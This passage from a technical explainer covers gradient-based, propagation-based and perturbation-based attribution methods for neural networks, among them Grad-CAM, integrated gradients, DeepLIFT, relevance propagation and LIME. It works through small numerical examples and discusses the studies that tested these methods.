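Two early methods changed the backward pass to get clearer pictures. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see what activates the units in the middle of a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each place. Their method, deconvolution, keeps one activation in a layer, sets the others to zero, and sends the one it kept back towards the pixels. Many networks also contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small area. Deconvolution records where each of those values came from and returns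 the signal there. In one case, it showed that a feature map in the fifth layer responded to the grass in the background, not to the objects in front of it.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution is the same as computing a gradient except at the ReLU units. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined the two rules into a third, guided backpropagation. The rules differ in when they let a value R, arriving from the layer above, pass back through a unit whose weighted sum on the forward pass was z:

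| Method | Passes R back if | z = 2, R = 3 | z = 2, R = −3 | z = −1, R = 3 | z = −1, R = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | z > 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | R > 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues trained a network without pooling layers, so deconvolution had no recorded positions to use and produced no recognisable structure from the higher layers. Guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures. Springenberg and colleagues note that neither method computes a true gradient, and Wang and colleagues consider it a clear drawback that neither can identify negative influences on the output.

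Deconvolution and guided backpropagation can also miss positive influences. The function min(1, x1 + x2), which a network computes as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), has an output of 0.5 at (0.2, 0.3), and raising either input raises the output at a rate of 1. The output subtracts the ReLU unit, so the value passed back to that unit is −1. The plain gradient multiplies this value by the input weights of −1 and gives (1, 1). Both methods instead replace the −1 with 0 and give (0, 0), missing that the inputs raise the output by suppressing a unit that lowers it. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of guided backpropagation, states more generally that a pixel stands out only if it connects to the output through a path of active units with positive derivatives at every step.

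Guided backpropagation also reveals little about which class it is explaining. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that it produced nearly identical maps for the cat and the dog in one photograph. They then showed people maps made from pictures with two kinds of object and asked which of the two each map depicted. People were right 44 per cent of the time with guided backpropagation, no better than guessing, and 53 per cent with deconvolution, whose maps are less attractive.

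### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations for why plain gradient maps look speckled. The scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, or the gradient might fluctuate meaninglessly with tiny changes to the image. They examined the second explanation by gradually changing a photograph into a copy that looks the same to people. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel varied widely across them.

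Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of n noisy copies of the picture:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + εᵢ)

M is the plain gradient map, and each εᵢ is random noise with standard deviation σ. Too little noise leaves the map speckled, and too much loses the structure of the image. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values usually worked well, though the best level varied between images. More samples give a smoother map but take more computing time. They saw little change beyond 50 samples. Random error shrinks with the square root of n, so going from 50 to 200 samples halves the remaining error but takes four times the computing time.

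Taking more samples doesn't correct a badly chosen σ. As n grows, the result approaches the gradient of the network's average output over all noisy copies. This average is a blurred version of the original function, and σ sets the amount of blur. Noise can also push pixels outside their valid range, which happens to a pure white pixel in half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the speckle left in SmoothGrad maps to such samples and puts their share at about 12.6 per cent.

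Smilkov and colleagues compared maps by eye for 200 random images and found that SmoothGrad maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps, with highlights on the object rather than the background. The SmoothGrad maps are easier to read, but this doesn't settle which explanation of the speckle is right, because smoothing could hide any scattered pixels the network relies on.

### Grad-CAM

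Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, whose units often respond to whole parts of objects but still have a position in the image. If Aᵏ is the k-th feature map in that layer and S is the logit of the chosen class, the calculation is:

1. Find the gradient of S with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients over each feature map to get its weight, αₖ.
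3. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight.
4. Replace negative values with zero, which gives L = ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ).
5. Enlarge L to the size of the picture by interpolating between cells.

Suppose the layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells:

| Cell | A¹ | Gradient for A¹ | A² | Gradient for A² | 0.5A¹ − 0.25A² | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
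| Top right | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The gradients average 0.5 for the first feature map and −0.25 for the second, and these averages are the maps' weights. The finished saliency map is bright in the top-left cell and faint in the bottom-left cell. Interpolation gives the point halfway between those two cells a value of 1.25.

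Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because these probably belong to other classes in the picture. Keeping them raised the error in locating ImageNet objects from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. Reversing the sign of the gradients produces a map of the regions that count against the class. In the example, this map has 0.5 at the top right, 1 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere.

The averaging in step 2 comes from an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM). CAM works only on networks that average each feature map and compute the logits directly from those averages. In these networks the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, so averaging the gradients loses no information. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM then gives the same map as CAM, up to scale. In other networks the gradient varies from cell to cell. If we multiply each activation in the example by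 its own gradient, the bottom-left cell gets 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, although Grad-CAM marks it as evidence for the class.

Grad-CAM maps are coarse because the last convolutional layer has few cells. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the feature maps are 14 by 14 and the picture is 224 by 224, so each cell corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels. Enlarging the map makes it smooth without adding detail. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest this coarseness as one reason their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their units respond to simpler local patterns, and maps made from them locate objects less well. For the leaf network, a Grad-CAM map could point to the lower left corner but might not distinguish the mark from the soil around it.

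Selvaraju and colleagues recover detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. They call the result Guided Grad-CAM, and people who were shown it identified the class 61 per cent of the time. But most of the information about the class comes from Grad-CAM. The fine lines come from guided backpropagation, which gives nearly the same picture whether the class being explained is "cat" or "dog".

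Deconvolution and guided backpropagation are now mainly of historical interest. In *xAI-CV* (2025), Nguyen, Pham and Vo describe them as early attempts to clean up the plain gradient, and Grad-CAM as the method that became the standard. Sarpong and Commey include Grad-CAM in their six leading examples of attribution methods, but none of the older gradient maps. Grad-CAM's successors include Grad-CAM++, for pictures with several objects of one class, and Layer-CAM, which combines several layers to get sharper maps. Nguyen and colleagues consider these methods unsuitable for vision transformers, which lack the kind of convolutional layers the methods need. For transformers, they describe maps that combine attention scores with gradients. They also warn that many saliency methods produce similar maps even after the network's weights are randomised.

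### When the output stops responding

Sensitivity and contribution can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments that grow to a total of 1.05x1 + 10x2 after ten years, where x1 and x2 are the amounts invested. The gradient, which measures sensitivity, is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds far more to the total if it goes into the second investment. But if someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000.

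These contributions are the gradient times the input, and researchers also use this method on deep networks. It implicitly uses zero as the baseline, so if black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background can never appear on the map, even if the network recognised the ball. The multiplication also makes maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of that sharpness may come from edges in the photograph itself.

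For a linear function that is zero at the baseline, gradient times input splits the output exactly among the inputs. It also does this for min(1, x1 + x2) when x1 + x2 is less than 1. At (0.4, 0.3), for example, the gradient is (1, 1), so the products are 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to the output of 0.7.

At (1, 0.5) the ReLU unit is inactive, so the function is saturated and its gradient is (0, 0). Gradient times input is (1 × 0, 0.5 × 0), which is also (0, 0), although the inputs raised the output from 0 to 1. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, but here it contains no information about how much each input contributed, and multiplying it by the inputs can't add any.

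SmoothGrad helps only if some noisy copies fall below the ceiling. With σ = 0.15, fewer than 1 per cent do, and an average over 50 copies will be exactly (0, 0) about 63 per cent of the time. With σ = 0.5, the expected result is (0.24, 0.24). This result depends on the noise level, and it gives both inputs the same score although one is twice as large as the other. Grad-CAM also fails if the logit saturates above the last convolutional layer, because the gradients it averages are then zero.

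The photographer's mark could therefore be entirely responsible for the leaf network's output and still be dark on all these maps. If making the mark slightly fainter doesn't change the logit, the gradient in that corner is zero.

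## Dividing an output among the inputs

The gradient of min(1, x1 + x2) is zero at (1, 0.5), but it is nonzero along the path from the baseline (0, 0) until the output reaches 1. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, integrates the gradient along the whole path from the baseline to the input. Its scores satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation aim for scores that add up in a similar way, but they pass scores back through the network one layer at a time.

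### Integrated gradients

Let F be the output to explain, x the input and x′ the baseline. The method moves from x′ to x in a straight line, averages the gradient for each input along that line, and multiplies the average by the distance that the input moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

To prove completeness, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point of the line. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over all inputs of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the sum term by term gives the sum of the scores, which therefore equals F(x) − F(x′).

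ReLU networks have creases where the gradient is undefined, but this doesn't affect integrated gradients if the line from the baseline to the input crosses them only at isolated points. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the counterexample of max(x1, x2), where the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the crease, so the attributions are undefined.

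For min(1, x1 + x2), the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) consists of the points (α, 0.5α). The two inputs sum to 1.5α, which reaches the maximum output of 1 at α = 2/3. The gradient is (1, 1) before that point and (0, 0) after it, so the average gradient is 2/3 for each input. The scores are 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 and 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3, which add up to the output's increase of 1.

Because of completeness, the scores can be read as shares. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46 per cent of the prediction score and all other pairs −3 per cent. In a related network, several atoms of one molecule got identical scores even though their neighbours differed. This led the researchers to a flaw in the architecture.

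### What the axioms single out

Completeness alone leaves a great deal open. Wang and colleagues point out that one equation for many unknown scores has infinitely many solutions. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore argued from several axioms, properties that they think any attribution should have. They took this route because no experiment they could think of would separate the faults of an attribution method from the faults of the network. Besides completeness, the axioms are:

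- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. A feature on which the function doesn't depend gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- **Linearity.** The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and they have equal values at the input and equal values at the baseline, they get equal scores.

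Integrated gradients satisfies all of these axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that it is the only method of its kind that does. They argued that the axioms other than symmetry rule out everything except path methods, which integrate the gradient along some path from the baseline to the input, and that symmetry then rules out every path except the straight line.

The small function shows how much the scores depend on the route. They are 1 and 0 if x1 rises to 1 before x2 rises, and 0.5 and 0.5 if x2 rises first. The Shapley value, an older rule from game theory, averages the scores from the two orders, giving 0.75 and 0.25. All three pairs of scores satisfy completeness.

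Symmetry doesn't exclude the other routes, because it only applies when the two inputs have equal values. A method could follow the straight line whenever x1 = x2 and otherwise raise x1 first. It would satisfy the axiom by treating equal inputs equally, but would still give 1 and 0 at (1, 0.5). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report counterexamples like this, and others that affect the first step of the argument.

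They then prove that different sets of axioms do single out integrated gradients. One set adds the requirement that scores stay the same when an input is converted to another scale, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This forces the route to have the same shape for every input and baseline, so a route that is straight for equal inputs must be straight for all. Another set uses proportionality, which requires the scores from a zero baseline to be proportional to the inputs' values when the function depends only on the sum of its inputs. Our function depends only on x1 + x2, so proportionality fixes the ratio at 2 to 1 and completeness fixes the total, which gives 2/3 and 1/3 without any integral.

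So the case for those two numbers is as good as the case for proportionality. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that this axiom looks more natural for investors who share a return than for the inputs of a network, and they doubt that a single best method exists. The function min(x1, x2) supports their doubt. If the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients credits x1 with the whole rise in the output, because x1 is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline and so determines the output. The Shapley value gives each input half, because neither could have raised the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. An impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues further limits what complete methods can establish.

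### Choosing a baseline

The baseline can change the scores more than the route does. Here are the scores for the same function and the same input, (1, 0.5), from four baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Part of the line below the ceiling | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
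| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With the baseline (1, 0), the output stays at its maximum throughout, so there is no change to divide. Attributions of zero to both inputs correctly answer what raised the output above its value at (1, 0).

For photographs, a black baseline gives anything black a score of zero, just as the gradient times the input does. With a white baseline, a photographer's mark could receive a score if it were black but not if it were white. A blurred copy of the picture keeps its broad colours, so the scores go mostly to edges and fine detail. Random noise, like a black image, contains no objects, but Sundararajan and colleagues expect a black baseline to show edges more cleanly.

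"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline input for which the output is close to zero, and adds that this is not enough. A tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring the score for "elephant" to zero, but a map made from that baseline would partly reflect the microscope and the change. For text, the paper uses a list of zeros in place of each word's embedding. No real word has that embedding, but training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

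Another option is to compute the scores from many baselines, such as random training examples, and average them. The scores then add up to the output minus the average output over those baselines. Averaging the scores is different from using the average baseline. For the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0), the averaged scores are 1/3 and 1/6, while their midpoint, (0.5, 0), gives 0.25 and 0.25. For DNA, where a black image has no obvious counterpart, Shrikumar and colleagues either used the background frequencies of the four letters as the baseline or averaged the scores over shuffled copies of each sequence.

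Someone who already suspects the mark can use the same photograph without it as the baseline. Suppose the logit for disease minus the logit for health is 6 with the mark and −2 without it. Only the pixels of the mark differ, so their scores must add up to 8, and every other pixel scores zero. This isolates the mark's effect, but it can't help anyone discover the mark.

### Which output, how many steps

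When the output is a probability, the total to be divided among the inputs is limited because the output saturates near 0 or 1. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a sigmoid, the two-class version of softmax, applied to x1 + x2. At the baseline (0, 0) the output is 0.5. For the input (50, 0) the output is almost exactly 1, so x1 gets a contribution of 0.5. For (100, 100) the output is also almost exactly 1, so each input gets only 0.25, even though x1 has doubled. They therefore compute contributions to the logit. When there are several classes, they also subtract each input's average contribution across all classes, because raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

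A computer approximates the integral with an average over points on the line. With ten evenly spaced points (α = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1), six lie below the ceiling in our example, so the scores are 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9. With fifty points, the scores are 0.66 and 0.33. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise checking the sum and adding points if it is too far from the correct total.

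The check detects only numerical error. With the baseline (1, 0), both inputs get a share of zero, and these shares pass the check exactly. Any other complete method would pass too, however it divided the output. Not every network needs the integral. In tests on handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as the gradient times the input, which suggests that saturation was rare there.

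The integral can also be divided among hidden units. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) describes how to follow the part of the gradient that passes through one unit. Adding up that part for all inputs gives the unit's conductance. For the leaf network, conductance could identify a few units that carry most of the mark's contribution.

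### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues) replaces gradients with slopes between two points. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the input, and records how much each unit changed. For a weighted sum, each term contributes its own change. For a nonlinear function of one number, such as ReLU, the rescale rule uses the ratio of the output's change to the input's change. DeepLIFT then multiplies these ratios backward through the network, as backpropagation does with gradients, to get the scores.

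For the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the calculation is:

1. The unit's weighted sum falls from 1 at the baseline to −0.5 at the input, a change of −1.5. Of this, −1 comes from x1 and −0.5 from x2.
2. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is −1 / −1.5 = 2/3.
3. The output layer multiplies by −1, so the scores are −1 × 2/3 × −1 = 2/3 and −0.5 × 2/3 × −1 = 1/3.

The scores match integrated gradients and need one backward pass rather than dozens. They match because the unit's weighted sum changes at a constant rate along the straight line, so the ReLU's average gradient equals its slope between the line's two ends. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves more generally that the rescale rule at a single layer is integrated gradients applied to that layer.

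With more layers the two can differ, because the average of a product is usually not the product of the averages. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Both f and g give 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the inputs for both functions. DeepLIFT gives the same numbers for f but 2 and −1 for g. In g, the sum entering the last ReLU is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so DeepLIFT takes the ReLU's slope to be 1. But along the straight line from the baseline to the input, that sum first drops below zero, because x2 starts to lower it before x1 passes 1. The last unit is therefore inactive for half the distance. DeepLIFT compares only the end points, so it doesn't account for this.

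DeepLIFT therefore breaks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two training runs could produce the same function but different explanations. This objection is serious if the goal is to explain the function, but it matters less if the goal is to understand how one particular network arrives at its output, since f and g compute it in different ways. Sarpong and Commey note, however, that DeepLIFT's rescale rule converges to integrated gradients when the increments in the input are small.

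Integrated gradients and the rescale rule both credit only the smaller input of min(x1, x2), which Shrikumar and colleagues consider misleading. Their second rule, RevealCancel, handles the positive and negative changes entering a unit separately and averages over the two orders of adding them, much like a Shapley value. It gives each input half the credit. They tested RevealCancel on simulated DNA with two short patterns planted in it, using a network trained to detect, among other things, whether both were present. Integrated gradients and the rescale rule occasionally missed one of the patterns. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, but using it in every layer made the scores noisier.

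### Relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide the output itself among the inputs, without using a second input for comparison. They set the last layer's relevance equal to the output, then distribute each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it. Their conservation rule requires the relevance in every layer to add up to the same total.

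Many ways of sharing satisfy this rule. The basic one is proportional. If unit i has activation aᵢ and feeds unit j through the weight wᵢⱼ, it receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where zⱼ is the whole weighted sum, including the bias. A unit's relevance is the total that it receives from all the units above it.

Suppose a unit has inputs 3, 1 and 2, weights 1, 2 and −1, a bias of 1, and a relevance of 4. The terms are 3, 2, −2 and 1, which add up to z = 4. The table compares the basic rule with two variants. The epsilon rule moves z away from zero by a small amount ε before dividing. The alpha-beta rule shares α times the relevance among the positive terms and β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α + β = 1.

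| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Bias | Lost to ε | Total for the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Positive terms only (α = 1, β = 0) | 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 3.33 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | 4 | 2.67 | −4 | 1.33 | 0 | 2.67 |

The variants exist because the basic rule produces very large scores when z is close to zero. If the bias were −2.9 and the unit's relevance 1, z would be 0.1, and the basic rule would give the inputs 30, 20 and −20, and the bias −29. With ε = 1, the inputs would get about 2.7, 1.8 and −1.8. A larger ε gives less noisy maps but leaves more of the output unassigned. The positive-terms rule also keeps the scores bounded, but it ignores all evidence against the class.

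Practitioners often use different rules in different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of networks for tissue images, used the epsilon rule in the last, fully connected layer and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. The resulting attribution map depends on the combination of rules chosen.

In every row of the table, the bias takes a share, so the inputs' scores no longer add up to the output. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) at (1, 0.5), the ReLU gives 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the output layer's bias. Under the basic rule, that bias keeps all the relevance and both inputs score 0. Bach and colleagues also describe splitting the bias equally among the inputs of a linear classifier. Doing that at both layers here gives scores of 1 and 0, which add up to the output, but the second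 input scores 0 only because its term, −0.5, cancels its half of the hidden layer's bias, 0.5.

This failure is another case of the saturation problem. According to Sarpong and Commey, the epsilon rule is related to the gradient times the input on ReLU networks without biases. The baseline is also only partly missing, because an input of 0 gets no share of the output under any rule in the table.

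DeepLIFT never gives a bias a score, because a bias is the same for the baseline and the input, so it drops out of the difference. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a ReLU that has a bias of −10. For an input of 11, the output is 1. Gradient times input and the basic relevance rule both give 11 to the input and −10 to the bias, while DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives 1 to the input. Just below an input of 10, all three methods give the input a score of zero, so its score under the first two jumps from 0 to 10 as the input passes 10.

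### Attention weights as explanations

Transformers seem to have built-in attributions. At each position, an attention step gives every token it can draw on a positive weight. The weights add up to 1, and the step uses them to average lists of numbers called values. Deng and colleagues count methods that aggregate these weights as a separate family of attributions.

However, a word's contribution depends on its value as well as its attention weight. Suppose a step gives two words the weights 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are single numbers, 1 and 3. The result is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the second word supplies 43 per cent of it with 20 per cent of the attention. If its value were −3, it would lower the result by 0.6, which a positive weight doesn't show. After the first layer, each position also contains a mixture of several words, so attention to a position isn't attention to the word there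 alone. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues raised a related objection about recurrent networks with attention. The weights give an incomplete picture because a word can also affect the output through the memory that the network carries from one word to the next.

In 2019, Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks that classified texts and answered questions. The weights often agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. For many texts, they also found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They concluded that attention is not an explanation.

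Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that this conclusion went too far. Jain and Wallace had picked new attention weights for one text at a time without changing the rest of the network, although a network learns both together. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to give similar predictions with different attention, which was harder. On some datasets, networks with uniform weights did about as well as the originals, so attention hardly mattered there and its weights could not have explained much. Wiegreffe and Pinter also put learned weights into a simpler model that had no access to context. The weights improved its performance, so they do contain information about which words matter.

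The reply makes attention weights a possible source of evidence again, but it doesn't show that they are shares of an output. Their weak agreement with gradients counts against them less than it first appears to, because gradients fail under saturation and are a poor standard. The arithmetic of the values is the stronger objection, and it also applies to transformers.

### Relevance rules for transformers

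Relevance propagation can include the values, but two parts of a transformer break its conservation rule. The first is the product of weights and values. In the example, gradient times input gives 1.4 to the weights and 1.4 to the values, a total of 2.8, which is twice the amount to be divided. The second is layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position to a standard size. Doubling all its inputs leaves its output essentially unchanged, so gradient times input adds up to about zero and the relevance disappears.

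In 2022 Ali and colleagues proposed treating the attention weights and the scaling factors as constants. All the credit then goes to the values, which receive 0.8 and 0.6 in the example. This restores the total but gives no credit to whatever made the network attend to those words.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, passes layer normalisation's relevance straight through and splits the product's relevance equally. The values get 0.4 and 0.3, and so do the weights. The weights' half then has to go back through the softmax that produced them. If the softmax has inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ, and the outputs hold relevance Rᵢ, the rule is

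relevance of xᵢ = xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × ΣR)

Softmax inputs of 1.39 and 0 produce the weights 0.8 and 0.2. The first input gets 1.39 × (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.7), or about −0.22, and the second gets 0. The negative sign makes sense because more attention to the first word means less to the second, whose value is larger. But the inputs' scores total −0.22, while the step started with 0.7. The difference stays with a constant term, as it does with a bias, so even these rules don't give complete scores for the words.

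Achtibat and colleagues reported that, in models including LLaMA 2, removing tokens in order of their AttnLRP scores affected the output more than removing them in order of gradients, attention weights or scores from earlier relevance rules. AttnLRP needs roughly one backward pass, even for models where integrated gradients would need hundreds.

Later evaluations support relevance rules for language models, but researchers keep finding gaps in them. Bakish and colleagues argued in 2025 that existing rules leave out the positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents word order, and so lose the relevance that belongs to position. This omission seems important, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" differ only in word order. In the paper's tests, which included LLaMA 3, scoring pairs of a token and its position gave better results.

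Also in 2025, Jafari and colleagues replaced the activation of one component inside a model with its value from a different prompt and measured how the output changed. They then compared these changes with estimates from gradients and from relevance rules. For one kind of layer in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured changes was 0.006 for the gradient estimate and 0.956 for the relevance estimate. Few attribution methods have passed such a direct test, although it covered components inside the model and not the words of the prompt.

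## Removing inputs and fitting simple models

Changing part of an input and measuring how the output changes can produce an attribution as well as test one. Methods that do this need only the model's outputs, so they also work on models whose weights are secret or that aren't neural networks.

### Taking out one input at a time

Occlusion removes one feature, runs the network again and records how much the output falls. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how the output changed at each position. If the square is 16 pixels wide and moves 16 pixels at a time, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes 196 runs.

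One way to remove an input is to set it to zero, and the input's score is how much the output then falls. For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 0.5), the output is 1 with both inputs, 0.5 without the first and 1 without the second. The scores are therefore 0.5 and 0, which account for only half of the output's rise from zero. The second input scores 0 because the first alone brings the output to its maximum of 1. At (1, 1), either input alone does this, so both score 0, although removing both would reduce the output to 0.

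Occlusion misses any feature that has a substitute elsewhere in the input. Suppose the photographer had printed her mark in two corners and either copy was enough for the leaf network. Covering one corner would not change the output, so the map would be dark at both. Covering two positions at a time would reveal the marks, but 196 positions make 19,110 pairs, and even this would miss the marks if there were a third copy.

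The size of the square also matters. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) used squares of different sizes to explain why a network had labelled a picture "match stick". Larger squares produced a larger area of positive evidence around the flame. A small square may leave enough of an object visible for the network to recognise it, while a large one covers several things at once. The square also adds edges, which the network may respond to.

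### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, remove many parts at once in random combinations, then summarise the results with a simple model. They call the method LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. For an image it has five steps:

1. Divide the picture into segments, patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies with a random selection of segments greyed out, and record the network's probability for the chosen class on each copy.
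3. Give each copy the weight e^(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Choose a small number of segments, such as ten, with a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero.
5. Fit a linear model to those segments by weighted least squares. Each segment's coefficient is its score.

For text, words take the place of segments. This kind of explanation can't capture some patterns. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which the presence or absence of segments can't explain.

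The two-input function has only four possible copies, so we can fit the linear model to all four. We set D² to the number of inputs removed and leave out step 4.

| Width σ | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Unlimited | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In a narrow neighbourhood, the copy with both inputs removed has almost no weight, and the other three give exactly the occlusion scores. As the neighbourhood widens, the second input also gets credit for its effect when the first is absent. Nothing in the function determines which width is right. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) shows the same difficulty in an example where one class lies between two regions of another, and scores near the boundaries differ significantly between a narrow and a wide neighbourhood. According to *Green LIME* (2025), researchers still haven't settled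 how to choose the width. A strongly curved boundary requires a narrow neighbourhood, but users seldom know the boundary's shape.

A narrow neighbourhood can also make the scores depend on chance. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found that very small weights cause this instability, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the weights to protect LIME from sampling noise. With 20 segments and LIME's default width for images, 0.25, a copy missing one segment has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy missing half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about one random copy in 50,000 is missing at most one segment, so a sample of 16,384 copies will usually contain none. The penalty that keeps scores small then dominates the fit. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, two runs of LIME with 16,384 copies and different random seeds gave explanations with an overlap below 0.4. Two lists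 of ten segments that share five have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33.

The problem also occurs outside images. *S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 runs of LIME on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 synthetic cases per run. Only three features consistently appeared among the top five. Repeating LIME with several seeds reveals this kind of noise but not a badly chosen width, because every run uses the same width.

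### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether LIME helps people notice a shortcut. They chose its 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

The 27 subjects were graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's predictions, which were all correct except for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The subjects said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions and answered the same questions.

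| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some subjects may have just thought harder the second time. Nearly half had suspected the snow before seeing the explanations, probably because the two errors gave them a clue. The fruit growers' cooperative had no such clue, since its network made no errors on the test set. The study also didn't include a reliable classifier, so it can't show whether people would still trust one after seeing LIME's explanations.

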